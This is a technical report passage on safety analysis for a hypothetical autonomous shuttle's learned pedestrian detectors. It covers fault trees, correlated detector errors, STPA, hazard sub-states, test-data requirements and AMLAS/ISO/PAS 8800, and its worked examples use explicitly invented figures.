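  - No detector reports the pedestrian in time (AND)
    - C: the camera detector misses the pedestrian
    - L: the lidar detector misses the pedestrian
  - N: the planner receives a report but does not command braking
  - B: the planner commands braking, but the brakes respond too weakly

Working down the tree in small steps helps, because an analyst who jumped from the top event straight to "the detectors miss the pedestrian" would leave out N and B.

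A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one of them leaves a group that no longer does. The minimal cut sets of this tree are {C, L}, {N} and {B}. {N} and {B} are worth examining early because either event alone causes the hazard.

If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its members. The probability of the top event is then roughly the sum of the probabilities of all the minimal cut sets. This sum is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which two cut sets occur together, but the difference is negligible when the probabilities are small.

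Suppose, again with invented figures, that each detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, that N happens in 1 encounter in 10 million, and that B happens in 3 in 10 million. Then

P(top) ≈ (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) + 1/10,000,000 + 3/10,000,000 = 1.4 in a million

The chance that both detectors miss the same person is 1 in a million per encounter. At 40 encounters an hour, this would happen about once in 25,000 hours. That estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the detectors' errors are independent.

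### Errors with a common cause

The general rule for an AND gate is

P(C and L) = P(C) × P(L given C)

The second factor is the lidar detector's miss rate among people the camera detector missed. NASA's handbook warns that if the two detectors' errors are not independent, the probability that both miss the same person may be far higher than the product of their ordinary miss rates.

Suppose that 5% of each detector's misses have a cause that also affects the other detector. Mud on the housing that the camera and the lidar share would do this, as would a parked van that hides the pedestrian from both. Engineers call this share the beta factor, β. With *p* as the miss rate of each detector,

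P(both miss) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 5 in 100,000

This is about fifty times the earlier figure, and both of the shuttle's detectors would now miss a person about once in 490 hours. Almost all of the new figure comes from the first term. In the tree, the common cause is a new basic event that is a minimal cut set by itself, so the AND gate does not protect against it.

Adding more detectors does not help much either. A third detector would shrink the second term, which is already tiny, but if the mud covers it too, the first term stays at 5 in 100,000. NASA's example has three components, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. If their failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion cases. If 1% of failures have a common cause, the figure rises to 1 in 100,000, 10,000 times as high.

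The handbook's rule of thumb is to include common causes wherever a system has identical active components, such as two pumps of the same model. A team that followed only this rule might omit common causes for the shuttle's detectors because a camera and a lidar are very different devices, even though they share a housing, a power supply and a view of the same street.

### Conditions that are hard for both detectors

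A common cause can be that some encounters are harder than others, even without one identifiable event like mud. Suppose that in 90% of encounters each detector misses 1 person in 10,000, and that in the other 10%, perhaps in rain with people half hidden by parked vehicles, each misses 1 in 100. Suppose also that the errors are independent within each condition.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Each detector misses | Both detectors miss |
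|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Poor | 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All encounters | 100% | 1.09 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

An engineer who knows only the average miss rate would multiply it by itself and get 0.00109² ≈ 1.2 in a million. The correct calculation multiplies within each condition first and then averages:

0.9 × 0.0001² + 0.1 × 0.01² ≈ 1 in 100,000

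The first answer is more than eight times too low because the camera and the lidar both miss a larger share of pedestrians in the poor condition. Only 10% of encounters take place in that condition, but they account for 92% of the people the camera misses. The lidar misses 1 in 100 people there. Overall, it misses about 1 in 109 of the people the camera has missed, compared with 1 in 917 of all pedestrians. The 1 in 109 rate is close to the 1 in 100 in the report's first collision estimate.

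More generally, if the miss rates *p* and *q* of two detectors vary from encounter to encounter, then

average of *pq* = (average of *p*) × (average of *q*) + covariance of *p* and *q*

The covariance is positive when the same encounters are hard for both detectors, and multiplying their average miss rates then underestimates how often both miss. It can also be negative. If the camera performed poorly in the 10% of encounters with low sun and the lidar in a different 10%, say those with drizzle, the average miss rates would not change, but both detectors would miss the same person only about 2 times in 10 million. This is the main argument for combining different kinds of sensor, and it applies only to the extent that their weaknesses differ.

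The rate at which both detectors miss also depends on the weather. In an autumn when 30% of encounters are in the poor condition, it triples to 3 in 100,000, even though neither detector has changed.

### What a basic event means for a learned detector

A basic event for a brake valve is usually a breakdown, and its probability comes from records of how often such valves break. Engineers can treat breakdowns of the shuttle's camera and computer the same way, and can expect the fallback function to detect many of them. A miss by the detector is different because it can happen when nothing has broken.

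Leveson and Thomas object to giving any software a probability of failure. Fault tree arithmetic requires random events, and they argue that software does not behave randomly. They are right about the detector, which normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same image. But the people who cross the road, their clothes and the light vary. A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore describes a detector on a particular road in a particular season, and the basic event should name the detector, its version, the road and the season.

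*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses a basic event of this kind in its fault tree for an aircraft's emergency braking system. The event represents insufficient performance by the learned component, and random hardware failures appear separately in the tree. Following aviation practice, the tree leaves out logic errors in conventional software. The probability assigned to the learned component's event is a budget carried over from earlier work, so it is a performance requirement rather than a measurement.

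A basic event can also be a pattern of errors over time, since one missed frame rarely matters. Suppose the detector processes ten frames in the half-second that the shuttle has to react, and misses a given pedestrian in 20% of frames. If the misses were independent, it would miss all ten frames about once in 10 million encounters. But if dark coats cause the misses, it might miss one person in five in every frame. The paper on out-of-distribution detectors assumes independence from one sample to the next, which keeps the algebra simple but is hard to defend for successive views of the same person.

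*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) puts patterns of error directly into the tree. Its top event is hazardous braking by an automated car, which can result from a run of missed detections, an underestimate of speed, or both. The calculation treats the two kinds of error as independent. For the shuttle, that assumption could be reasonable if the speed came from wheel sensors, but not if the camera supplied both the speed and the detections.

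Finally, the basic event can be the condition itself, such as low sun. An analyst can attach it to an INHIBIT gate, an AND gate that lets an event through only if a stated condition holds. The tree then shows why a miss occurs as well as how often. Low sun makes a miss more likely but not certain, so the team still has to measure the probability of a miss in low sun and assign it to the gate.

### Ways to handle dependent errors

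The simplest remedy is to draw or calculate a separate tree for each condition and weight the results by how common the conditions are. This avoids the mistake of multiplying averages. The National Academies also advise engineers to measure each learned component's error rate within each scenario. They conclude that current components fall short of safety-critical standards because nobody can guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. Dietterich (2025) explains in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* that a system's error can be arbitrarily large if it ends up operating mostly where the training data were thin. The next section covers how to choose the conditions.

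Separate trees still rely on independence within each condition. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested this on pairs of neural networks trained to classify small images, either handwritten letters or photographs of animals and machines. They measured how strongly the errors in each pair were correlated, where 0 corresponds to independence and 1 means both networks always fail on the same images.

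When both networks had the same training data, the correlation was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Separate training data reduced it to about 0.58 and 0.65, and changing the networks' structure made almost no difference. If two networks have the same error rate *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both wrong) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The letter networks with separate training data were each wrong about 10% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 1% of letters. With a correlation of 0.58, the formula gives about 6.5%.

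Gottschalk and colleagues then sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. If difficulty had explained the shared errors, the correlation should have vanished within each group. It fell to about 0.25 in the most uncertain group and stayed close to 1 in the most confident ones, so sorting by difficulty did not make the errors independent. Wrong labels may explain the high correlation in the confident groups, since two good networks would both be marked wrong on the same mislabeled images.

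These were simple networks on tiny images, and both networks in a pair saw the same picture, so 0.58 is not a reliable estimate for a camera and a lidar. In a further test, Gottschalk and colleagues gave the networks different views of three-dimensional digits to imitate different sensors. The correlation fell further, but not enough to get the full benefit of independence. They also trained networks specifically to make different mistakes, which could bring the average correlation down to zero but made the individual networks less accurate. Even a small correlation matters when errors are rare. In the shuttle example with good and poor conditions, the correlation is only 0.008, but both detectors miss together more than eight times as often as they would if their misses were independent.

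In a component fault tree, each component has its own small tree, which describes how faulty inputs and internal causes lead to faulty outputs. Engineers join these trees along the system's architecture, so after retraining the camera detector, they can replace its tree and keep the rest. A version that Zeller proposed in 2022 covers functional insufficiencies as well as faults. But rain affects several components at once without passing through the connections between them, so engineers have to add this shared cause deliberately.

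A Bayesian network can represent such links. It is a diagram in which arrows run from each factor to the factors it influences, with a table of probabilities for every combination. Unlike a fault tree, it does not require the basic causes to be independent, and a factor can have more than two values. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on a pair of vehicle sensors. Small and hidden objects impair the first sensor, while dense traffic and distance impair the second. The fault tree treats all four conditions as independent. In the Bayesian network, dense traffic also makes objects more likely to be hidden, so it affects both sensors.

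Gansch and colleagues calculated how much the rate of missed objects would fall if a given condition never occurred. For dense traffic, the fault tree gave an infinite improvement, because its logic allows no miss without dense traffic. The Bayesian network gave a factor of 3.6. For small objects, the fault tree gave a factor of 2.8 and the Bayesian network 1.5. A team that relied on the fault tree would overestimate the benefit of eliminating either condition.

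The effect on the total was much smaller. The published probabilities imply that the first sensor misses 1.50% of objects and the second 1.22%. Both miss the same object in 0.0193% of cases, about 6% more than the 0.0183% expected if their misses were independent. The increase is small because traffic has little influence on the first sensor in this model. The probabilities did not come from a real perception system, so the comparison shows how the two calculations differ but not how much shared conditions matter on real roads.

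Gansch and colleagues also show how a correlation can lead to the wrong remedy. In another invented example, good weather is the main cause of bright scenes and also helps a camera detector, so the detector performs better in bright scenes. An engineer who saw only this correlation might decide to brighten every image. In the model, doing so raises the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while shifting the images towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%.

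The most direct remedy is to measure how often both detectors miss the same person, but this takes a lot of data. If an event never occurs in testing, the number of trials needed to show with 95% confidence that it is rarer than some limit is about three divided by that limit. For a limit of 1 in a million, that is 3 million pedestrians, or 75,000 hours at 40 pedestrians an hour. If the team could assume independence, it could test each detector separately against a limit of 1 in 1,000, which would take only about 3,700 pedestrians per detector. But Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly.

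Knowing the conditions reduces the burden somewhat. In the poor condition, both detectors miss the same person in 1 of 10,000 encounters, so 100,000 encounters would produce about ten joint misses, enough for a rough estimate. The team could stage many of these encounters with dummies. The good condition is harder to cover. If the detectors never missed the same person in 100,000 good encounters, this would show only that the rate is below 3 in 100,000, which is higher than the overall rate the team hopes to demonstrate. For good conditions, the team will probably have to assume some degree of dependence and show how the result changes with it.

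### When every part works and the system fails

All of these remedies are meant to improve the numbers in the tree. Leveson and Thomas raise the more basic objection that fault tree analysis divides a system into parts, analyzes them separately and then combines the results. This works only if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole system, and if feedback does not link the parts.

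They give the example of a ferry service in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When a ferry moved, the parked rental cars moved with it, and the devices disabled them. The service stopped until tow trucks arrived. The devices, the cars and the ferry had all worked as designed.

The shuttle could have a flaw of the same kind. Suppose that, to avoid needless stops, the planner brakes only after the same detector has reported a person twice in a row. At dusk the camera and the lidar each detect the woman at the crossing in every other frame, alternating so that one of them is always reporting her. Both detectors meet their specifications, but the planner never receives two reports in a row from the same one, so it drives on. In the tree this counts as N, because the planner receives reports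 but does not command braking. A team that estimated N only from bugs and breakdowns in the planner would have missed this case, since the planner follows its rule.

Feedback also causes problems. If the planner slows the vehicle, the camera detector has more time to recognise a pedestrian. The detector's miss rate therefore depends on the planner, whose behaviour depends on the detector. NASA's handbook tells analysts to cut such loops by counting only the internal failures of each part. This makes the tree solvable but removes the interaction that worries Leveson and Thomas.

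A fault tree can include any event the analyst has thought of, such as "the planner ignores alternating reports", but the method offers little help in thinking of such events. STPA does help, because analysts using it consider when the planner might withhold a braking command and what feedback could lead it to do so. Once the team knows about the rule behind this event, it should fix the rule, so a probability for the event would be of little use. No one can remove all of a learned detector's misses, so the rate of those that remain belongs in the tree.

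One of Leveson and Thomas's own cases supports the careful use of fault trees more than it undermines the method. A manufacturer calculated that cells in a type of aircraft battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours, yet two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Valves were supposed to direct the smoke outside, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them. A careful fault tree should include the possibility that a battery malfunction also disables the valves.

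Many engineers therefore use both methods. According to Gansch and colleagues, ISO 21448 recommends combining STPA with cause trees, which are adapted from fault trees, and with statistics on how often triggering conditions occur. *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) proposes adding STPA to future versions of the aviation industry's recommended practice, which already uses fault trees. For the shuttle, STPA might identify the scenario in which a wheelchair user comes out from behind a van. The team could then treat such encounters as a separate condition and measure how often both detectors miss.

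### Does STPA find everything that a fault tree finds?

Leveson and Thomas state that in all of the many evaluations comparing STPA with fault trees and similar methods, STPA found every cause the others found and many more, at much lower cost. They also report that in some evaluations, only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts had not been told about. If these results held in general, fault trees would be useful only for calculating probabilities.

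The method's developers make this claim without giving counts of causes or participants, and they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. Stoll is more cautious, writing that studies found STPA can "potentially" identify more causes.

STPA plausibly finds more than a fault tree does, partly because its scope is wider. A fault tree that follows aviation practice leaves out logic errors in conventional software, so any method that includes them will produce a longer list. But the length of a list is a poor measure of its value. Five language models using the same STPA tool differed fourfold in how many unsafe control actions they produced, which doesn't mean the longest list was four times as good.

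It is much harder to show that STPA finds *everything* the other methods find, since a single missed cause would disprove it. The result also depends on who does the analysis. The published STPA of an emergency brake in the previous section listed two causes as hazards, although experts wrote it. To separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst, a comparison would need several teams for each method, with similar experience, the same documents and the same number of hours. Reviewers who did not know which method had produced which cause would then merge duplicates and check the results against real accidents.

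Without the counts from such comparisons, the claim is too weak a reason to give up fault trees. The shuttle's team would need a fault tree even if the claim were true, because STPA does not estimate how often mud or low sun will blind both detectors.

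## Dividing a hazard into sub-states when a component is learned

H-1, in which the shuttle does not keep its stopping distance from people or objects in its path, is too broad to test. Mud, low sun and a wheelchair user behind a van can all lead to it, and each needs different tests and remedies. Engineers therefore divide a hazard, or the conditions in which it can arise, into narrower sub-states and write a requirement for each. This works well for brakes and steering but less well for a learned detector, because nobody wrote down where the detector's categories begin and end.

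### The conventional procedure

Leveson and Thomas derive sub-hazards by asking what the system needs to control to prevent the hazard. One example is the hazard "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground". Preventing it means controlling how the aircraft slows down, speeds up and steers, so they list three sub-hazards for deceleration, five for acceleration and two for steering. One of the deceleration sub-hazards is that the aircraft slows down too little after landing. The matching constraint is that deceleration must begin within a certain number of seconds and reach a certain rate, and the designers choose both numbers.

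The same question gives four sub-hazards for the fictional shuttle, with invented limits:

| What to control | Sub-hazard of H-1 | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | H-1.1: The shuttle slows too late or too gently for a person in its path | Slow at 3 m/s² or more within 0.5 s of the person entering the path |
| Drive | H-1.2: The shuttle speeds up until it can no longer stop before a person in its path | Keep the stopping distance below the gap |
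| Steering | H-1.3: The shuttle turns towards a person who was beside its path | Turn only if the new path is clear for the stopping distance |
| Speed where something blocks the view | H-1.4: The shuttle passes a parked van too fast to stop for someone who steps out | Pass at 10 km/h or less, which needs 2.7 m to stop |

The sub-states in a usable division must together cover the whole hazard. Someone must be able to observe which sub-state the system is in, and each sub-state must have a requirement that engineers can implement and check. If the team wants to add up the sub-states' probabilities, the sub-states must not overlap.

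The ten sub-hazards in the aircraft example are easy to observe and to write requirements for, since instruments measure speed, deceleration and heading. Deciding whether they cover the whole hazard takes more judgement. For example, a catering truck that reverses into a parked aircraft fits none of them. The team may decide that the truck is outside the system boundary, but it should record that decision.

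All four of the shuttle's constraints depend on knowing where people are or might be hidden. The shuttle gets much of this knowledge from the learned detector, so after the division, the hardest part of the problem is determining whether there is "a person in its path".

### Categories defined by examples

The team can decide whether "person" includes a child in a pram, a man on a mobility scooter or a worker climbing out of a manhole, but it can't program that decision into the detector, because training sets the detector's boundary between "person" and "no person".

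This can leave a gap that testing does not reveal. The requirement uses the team's definition of a person, the test compares the detector's output with human labels, and the shuttle acts on the output. If the labellers overlooked children in prams, the detector could miss every one of them and still get a perfect score.

A broader category, such as "anything the shuttle must not hit", can help because it includes the pram whether or not anybody recognises a child in it. The lidar rules, which group returns into obstacles, already come close to using such a category. But the planner would also brake for a plastic bag or a low branch, so somebody still has to decide which objects matter.

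A detector can classify an object correctly but be wrong about its position or relevance. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a road sign beside a motorway junction that applies only to vehicles leaving the motorway. A car that reads the sign correctly but misjudges its position might stop abruptly on the main carriageway. A division into only "detected" and "missed" does not cover this error.

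### True and believed states

The sub-hazards describe the true state of the world, but the planner acts on the state in its process model, and the two can differ. Suppose the shuttle approaches the hospital crossing 10,000 times and a person is in its path on 1,000 of those approaches. The camera detector misses 1 person in 1,000 and reports a person on 1% of the clear approaches. If the planner relied on the camera alone, the results would be:

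| | Planner believes a person is in the path | Planner believes the path is clear |
|---|---|---|
| **A person is in the path** | 999: the shuttle brakes correctly | 1: the shuttle drives on (H-1) |
| **The path is clear** | 90: the shuttle brakes needlessly (H-2 or H-3, depending on where and how hard) | 8,910: the shuttle drives on correctly |

An engineer who has labelled the recordings can tell all four cells apart, but the shuttle in service can determine only which column it is in. It classifies the path as clear on 8,911 approaches, and nothing in that classification distinguishes the one dangerous approach from the rest. Engineers can therefore check a constraint such as "brake when a person is in the path" in a test, but the planner has no direct way to check it while driving.

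The team can add sub-states that the shuttle can observe. For example, the team could require the shuttle to slow to 10 km/h whenever the camera reports a person and the lidar does not. This doesn't help when both detectors miss the same person, which happens more often than it would if their errors were independent.

The same table applies to the belief that a vehicle is inside its ODD. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Learned perception software classifies whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the feature can switch on where the driver still needs to steer.

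In the ISO 26262 analysis, this unintended activation needed only ordinary quality management and no safe state, because the driver remains responsible for the car. In the ISO 21448 analysis, the same event could cause severe injuries, and drivers could normally, but not always, control it. Abbaspour and colleagues then traced a possible cause to a flaw in what the software had learned. They assumed for the sake of discussion that the remaining risk was too high, so the case does not establish how dangerous the feature is. It is still a good reason to analyse a learned component's errors even when its ISO 26262 rating is low.

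### Errors that cut across the categories

Engineers tend to divide conditions by things they can name, such as rain, dusk or distance. A detector's errors may follow a different pattern. Suppose it misses half of all people whose outlines break up in a particular way against a striped background, and that such people make up 1 in 1,000 encounters in every kind of light and weather. The miss rate in each condition is then

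1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1 in 2,000

If the requirement is a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000, the detector meets it in every condition. Then a builder puts up a striped hoarding beside the hospital crossing, and the pattern occurs in 1 of 20 encounters there. The miss rate at the crossing rises to 1 in 40, although the light, the weather and the detector have not changed.

There is some evidence that errors cluster. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, describes a search for failures in a system that detects runways. The search fitted a statistical model to the results so far and used it to choose new cases. Some were likely in operation but poorly understood, some were near the edges of known failure regions, and others were inside them. With this method, 57.2% of the samples were in failure regions, compared with 0.6% under random sampling. This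 would hardly be possible if the failures were scattered at random.

The clusters may still have a human description. Engineers who looked through the runway failures might find an obvious common feature, such as glare, and could then add it to their list of conditions. The danger lies in clusters that nobody has found or can describe, because engineers can't turn them into sub-states with their own requirements.

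### Models with no intermediate output

An end-to-end model turns sensor readings directly into commands such as steering and braking. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with conventional control systems, in which engineers can verify perception, path planning and motor control separately. If the shuttle used such a model, the team would have no detector output on which to place a requirement such as "report the person's position to within 1 m".

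The team could still place a dummy on the road, measure the gap from outside and check whether the shuttle brakes in time. But if the shuttle did not brake, the team would not know whether the model had missed the dummy, misjudged its distance or registered it correctly and still failed to brake. Each failure would need a different remedy. The developers could train the model to report the distance as an additional output, though the model's braking might not depend on that output.

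### Retraining

Retraining can make the detector better on wheelchair users but worse on prams, so the team has to recheck its list of weak sub-states for each new version. It can replay old recordings through the new version, which is much cheaper than driving again, but the test is fair only if the developers kept those recordings out of training. Replaying can't show what the shuttle's sensors would have recorded next if the new version had made it brake earlier.

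How much analysis a change needs depends on what the team can show beforehand. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, sort the changes that a system makes to itself during operation into four types. For the shuttle, these could be:

- **No effect on safety functions (Type 0):** the shuttle changes the brightness of its passenger display.
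- **Safe in all conditions (Type I):** the shuttle switches to a slower speed profile that the team has already shown to be safe throughout the ODD.
- **Safe in some conditions (Type II):** the shuttle switches to a detector version that the team has approved only for rain, after confirming that it is raining.
- **Not shown to be safe in advance (Type III):** the detector goes on learning from each day's images while in service.

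In the last case, the old sub-states could stop applying between one trip and the next, and the shuttle itself would have to assess each change. A team that retrains the detector in the laboratory can avoid this by treating each version as a new component and approving it before use. ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's December 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, includes a clause on retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment.

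### What it costs to cover every condition

The most direct response to uneven errors is to divide the ODD into many conditions and test the detector in each. Suppose the team uses five factors:

| Factor | Classes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Overcast, high sun, low sun, deep shade | 4 |
| Weather | Dry, wet road, drizzle, light rain | 4 |
| Occlusion | Fully visible, partly hidden, mostly hidden | 3 |
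| Posture | Walking, standing, sitting, crouching, lying | 5 |
| Distance | Near, middle, far | 3 |

Every combination is one cell, so there are

4 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 720 cells

The team needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss (three divided by the limit of 1 in 1,000) to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate in one cell is below that limit. All 720 cells together need about 2.16 million. The encounters must be independent, so 100 successive frames of the same woman do not count as 100 encounters.

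At 40 pedestrians an hour, 2.16 million encounters would take 54,000 hours of driving if they were spread evenly over the cells. They would be uneven, so filling every cell would take longer. If a half-hidden person lying on the road in drizzle came up once in a million encounters, filling that one cell would take 3 billion encounters. The team could stage encounters with dummies, but at two minutes each, filling all 720 cells would take 72,000 hours, or about 25 years of eight-hour days.

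Allowing no misses makes the test even harder. A detector that missed 1 in 10,000 people in every cell, ten times better than required, would still miss about 216 people over the whole programme and fail in roughly a quarter of the cells. After one miss in a cell, the team would need about 4,700 encounters there without a second miss to make the same claim. The opposite error is also likely, since a detector exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would pass about 36 cells (5%) by luck.

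These figures apply when the team makes a separate claim about every cell. To show only that the average miss rate was below 1 in 1,000, it would need 3,000 encounters in total, provided they were representative of those on the road. But the average can be low even if the detector regularly misses one group of people. A sensible compromise is to merge cells where there is good reason to expect similar performance and to keep separate cells for conditions that the hazard analysis has identified, such as wheelchair users behind vans. The team then has to justify its assumption that performance is similar across the merged cells.

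A smaller ODD also helps. If the shuttle ran only in dry weather on dry roads, there would be 180 cells and 540,000 encounters.

Simulation can generate rare encounters on demand. The team then has to correct for having made them so common. Dietterich describes the standard correction. If *P*(*s*) is the probability of situation *s* on the road and *Q*(*s*) its probability in the simulation, each miss counts with weight *P*(*s*)/*Q*(*s*):

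miss rate ≈ (1/*N*) × the sum of *P*(*s*)/*Q*(*s*) over all simulated misses

where *N* is the number of simulated encounters. Say wheelchair users behind vans make up 1 in 1,000 encounters on the road and half of 10,000 simulated ones. Each of their misses gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If the detector misses 500 of these 5,000 people and nobody else, the estimated miss rate on the road is

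500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 1 in 10,000

A random sample of 10,000 encounters would contain about ten such people and perhaps one miss, too few to estimate anything.

The correction requires a good estimate of how often each situation occurs on the road, and the detector must perform on simulated images as it does on real ones. Weighting can't correct for a situation that the simulation never includes, such as a striped hoarding.

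The failures that a search finds can also be used as training data. Dietterich gives the example of AdvSim, which alters the paths of nearby vehicles to make a simulated self-driving system crash. The altered paths raised the number of collisions by 376%. After a single round of retraining on these cases, the system improved, colliding in 17.7% of them. Because the cases were deliberately difficult, this figure is not an accident rate.

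### Requirements for a learned detector

Dividing the ODD shows the team where to test. The team also needs to know what the detector must achieve there, which it should derive from the hazard. AMLAS, the method that Paterson and colleagues developed at the University of York, derives these requirements in its first two stages. The team first states what the system needs from the component, without mentioning machine learning. It then translates these needs into properties it can measure on the trained model and argues that the properties are equivalent to the needs.

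For H-1.1, the need is that the planner learns of any person in the path in time to stop. The translation could go as follows, again with invented figures:

1. **Distance.** The shuttle needs 11.5 m to stop from 25 km/h. If the detector can place a person up to 1 m too far away, the planner must treat someone reported at 12.5 m as if they were at 11.5 m.
2. **Time.** The stopping distance allows half a second for the reaction. If the planner and the brakes need 0.2 s, the detector has 0.3 s, or six frames at 20 frames per second.
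3. **Misses.** The team accepts that both detectors miss the same person in 1 of 100,000 encounters. If the lidar misses 1 in 100 of the people the camera has missed, the camera may miss 1 in 1,000.
4. **False reports.** Needless stops can cause H-2 and H-3, so the detector also needs a limit on reports of people who are not there.

The camera's allowed miss rate can differ between conditions. In light rain, if the lidar misses 1 in 20 of the people the camera misses, the camera can be allowed to miss at most 1 in 5,000 people. Showing that it meets this limit takes 15,000 encounters without a miss in each rainy cell, instead of 3,000.

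Under AMLAS, verification may reveal conditions in which the detector violates its requirements, and the team then revises the robustness requirements or collects more data. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes a similar loop in ISO/PAS 8800, in which developers may have to adjust the requirements if the AI system can't meet them. Relaxing a requirement is reasonable only if something else offsets the added risk. If the camera misses 1 in 500 people in rain, the team can't simply change the limit to 1 in 500. It could lower the shuttle's speed in rain, which gives the detector more frames and pedestrians more time to react, and then derive the limit again.

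The number at the top, 1 in 100,000, is the hardest to justify, and ISO/PAS 8800 gives limited help with it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states that the specification assumes developers have already turned the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. The paper argues that this assumption does not hold for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) makes the related criticism that ISO/PAS 8800 sets out what developers must achieve but leaves open how to verify and quantify it.

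Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, likewise warn that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not suit machine learning. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is one published attempt to carry out the full process. It applies AMLAS to a learned emergency braking system for pedestrians, using a simulator and a deliberately minimal ODD. These limits were probably wise because the number of cells grows quickly, but they leave open whether the same process is practical for a vehicle on a public road.

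### Dividing the task of a trained policy

Some systems have no separate detector to place a requirement on. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose RL-STPA for systems that learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that lead to higher reward. The result is a policy, a neural network that maps observations to actions. RL-STPA divides the policy's task rather than the policy itself. Engineers split the mission into phases, guided by their knowledge of the task or by groups of situations in which the network's internal activity is similar. They test the trained policy in each phase, with disturbances such as wind or sensor noise, and use the failures to set operating limits or change the training.

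Senczyszyn and colleagues tried this on a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. They divided the mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing, and reported results for obstacle avoidance. The drone started at a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach a target on the other side, 20 times in each condition:

| Wind speed | Successful runs |
|---|---|
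| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. The test exposed a weakness to wind that an overall success rate for the mission might have hidden. The result at 18 m/s is harder to interpret because that wind is faster than the drone's speed limit of 15 m/s, so even the best possible policy might have failed.

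Senczyszyn and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with winds up to 4.5 m/s. The first hazard they list is that the drone violates its minimum separation from obstacles, which they set at 0.25 m. The drone came closer than that even in the test with one tree and no wind, where every run counted as a success because the drone reached the target. The number of runs is also small, and one failure in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of more than 20%.

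They then added training in wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but left the results for future work. They acknowledge that the division into phases relies on expert judgement, that the tests may miss rare failures, and that a simulation may differ from reality.

Phases meet some of the conditions for a usable division. An observer can usually tell whether a drone is cruising or landing, and each phase can have its own requirement. The transitions between phases are less well covered. In the test, the drone always started at the same distance from the tree, but on a real mission its starting speed and heading would depend on the previous phase. If the shuttle used an end-to-end model, the team should test the hospital crossing both after a straight approach and after the bend before it.

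### Risk structures

A division into phases or cells treats each condition separately, although several hazards can be present at once and a response to one can cause another. Gleirscher and Kugele (2018), in *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning*, represent this formally. In their model, each hazard is in one of several phases: inactive, active, mitigated, or having contributed to a mishap, which is their word for an event of harm or loss. A hazard can have more than one mitigated phase. The state of the whole system is a list with one phase for each hazard:

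σ = (*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ)

A mishap is worse than an active hazard, an active hazard is worse than a mitigated one, and a mitigated hazard is worse than an inactive one. A state σ′ is at least as good as σ if this holds for every hazard separately:

σ ≤ σ′ if and only if *p*ᵢ ≤ *p*ᵢ′ for every *i*

An action that leads to a better state is a mitigation, and one that leads to a worse state is an endangerment. The states and the actions between them form a risk structure, which a planner can search for a sequence of actions that returns the system to a safe state.

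The number of states grows quickly here too. In *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles*, Gleirscher (2017) combined ten factors, including a sensor fault, an inattentive driver and low fuel, and got 7,128 states with 51,984 transitions. Counting only the direct ways into a dangerous state reduced this to 112 states and 372 transitions. Gleirscher also built a separate structure for each driving situation, because some factors matter only in certain situations. For instance, poor driving by a human can cause a near-collision only when a human is driving.

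For the shuttle, the main weakness of this method is that the planner needs correct information about which hazards are active. Gleirscher defines a near-collision partly by the distance to other objects, which the shuttle estimates with its detectors. When both detectors miss the woman at the crossing, H-1 is active in the world but inactive in the planner's risk structure, so the planner does not search for a mitigation.

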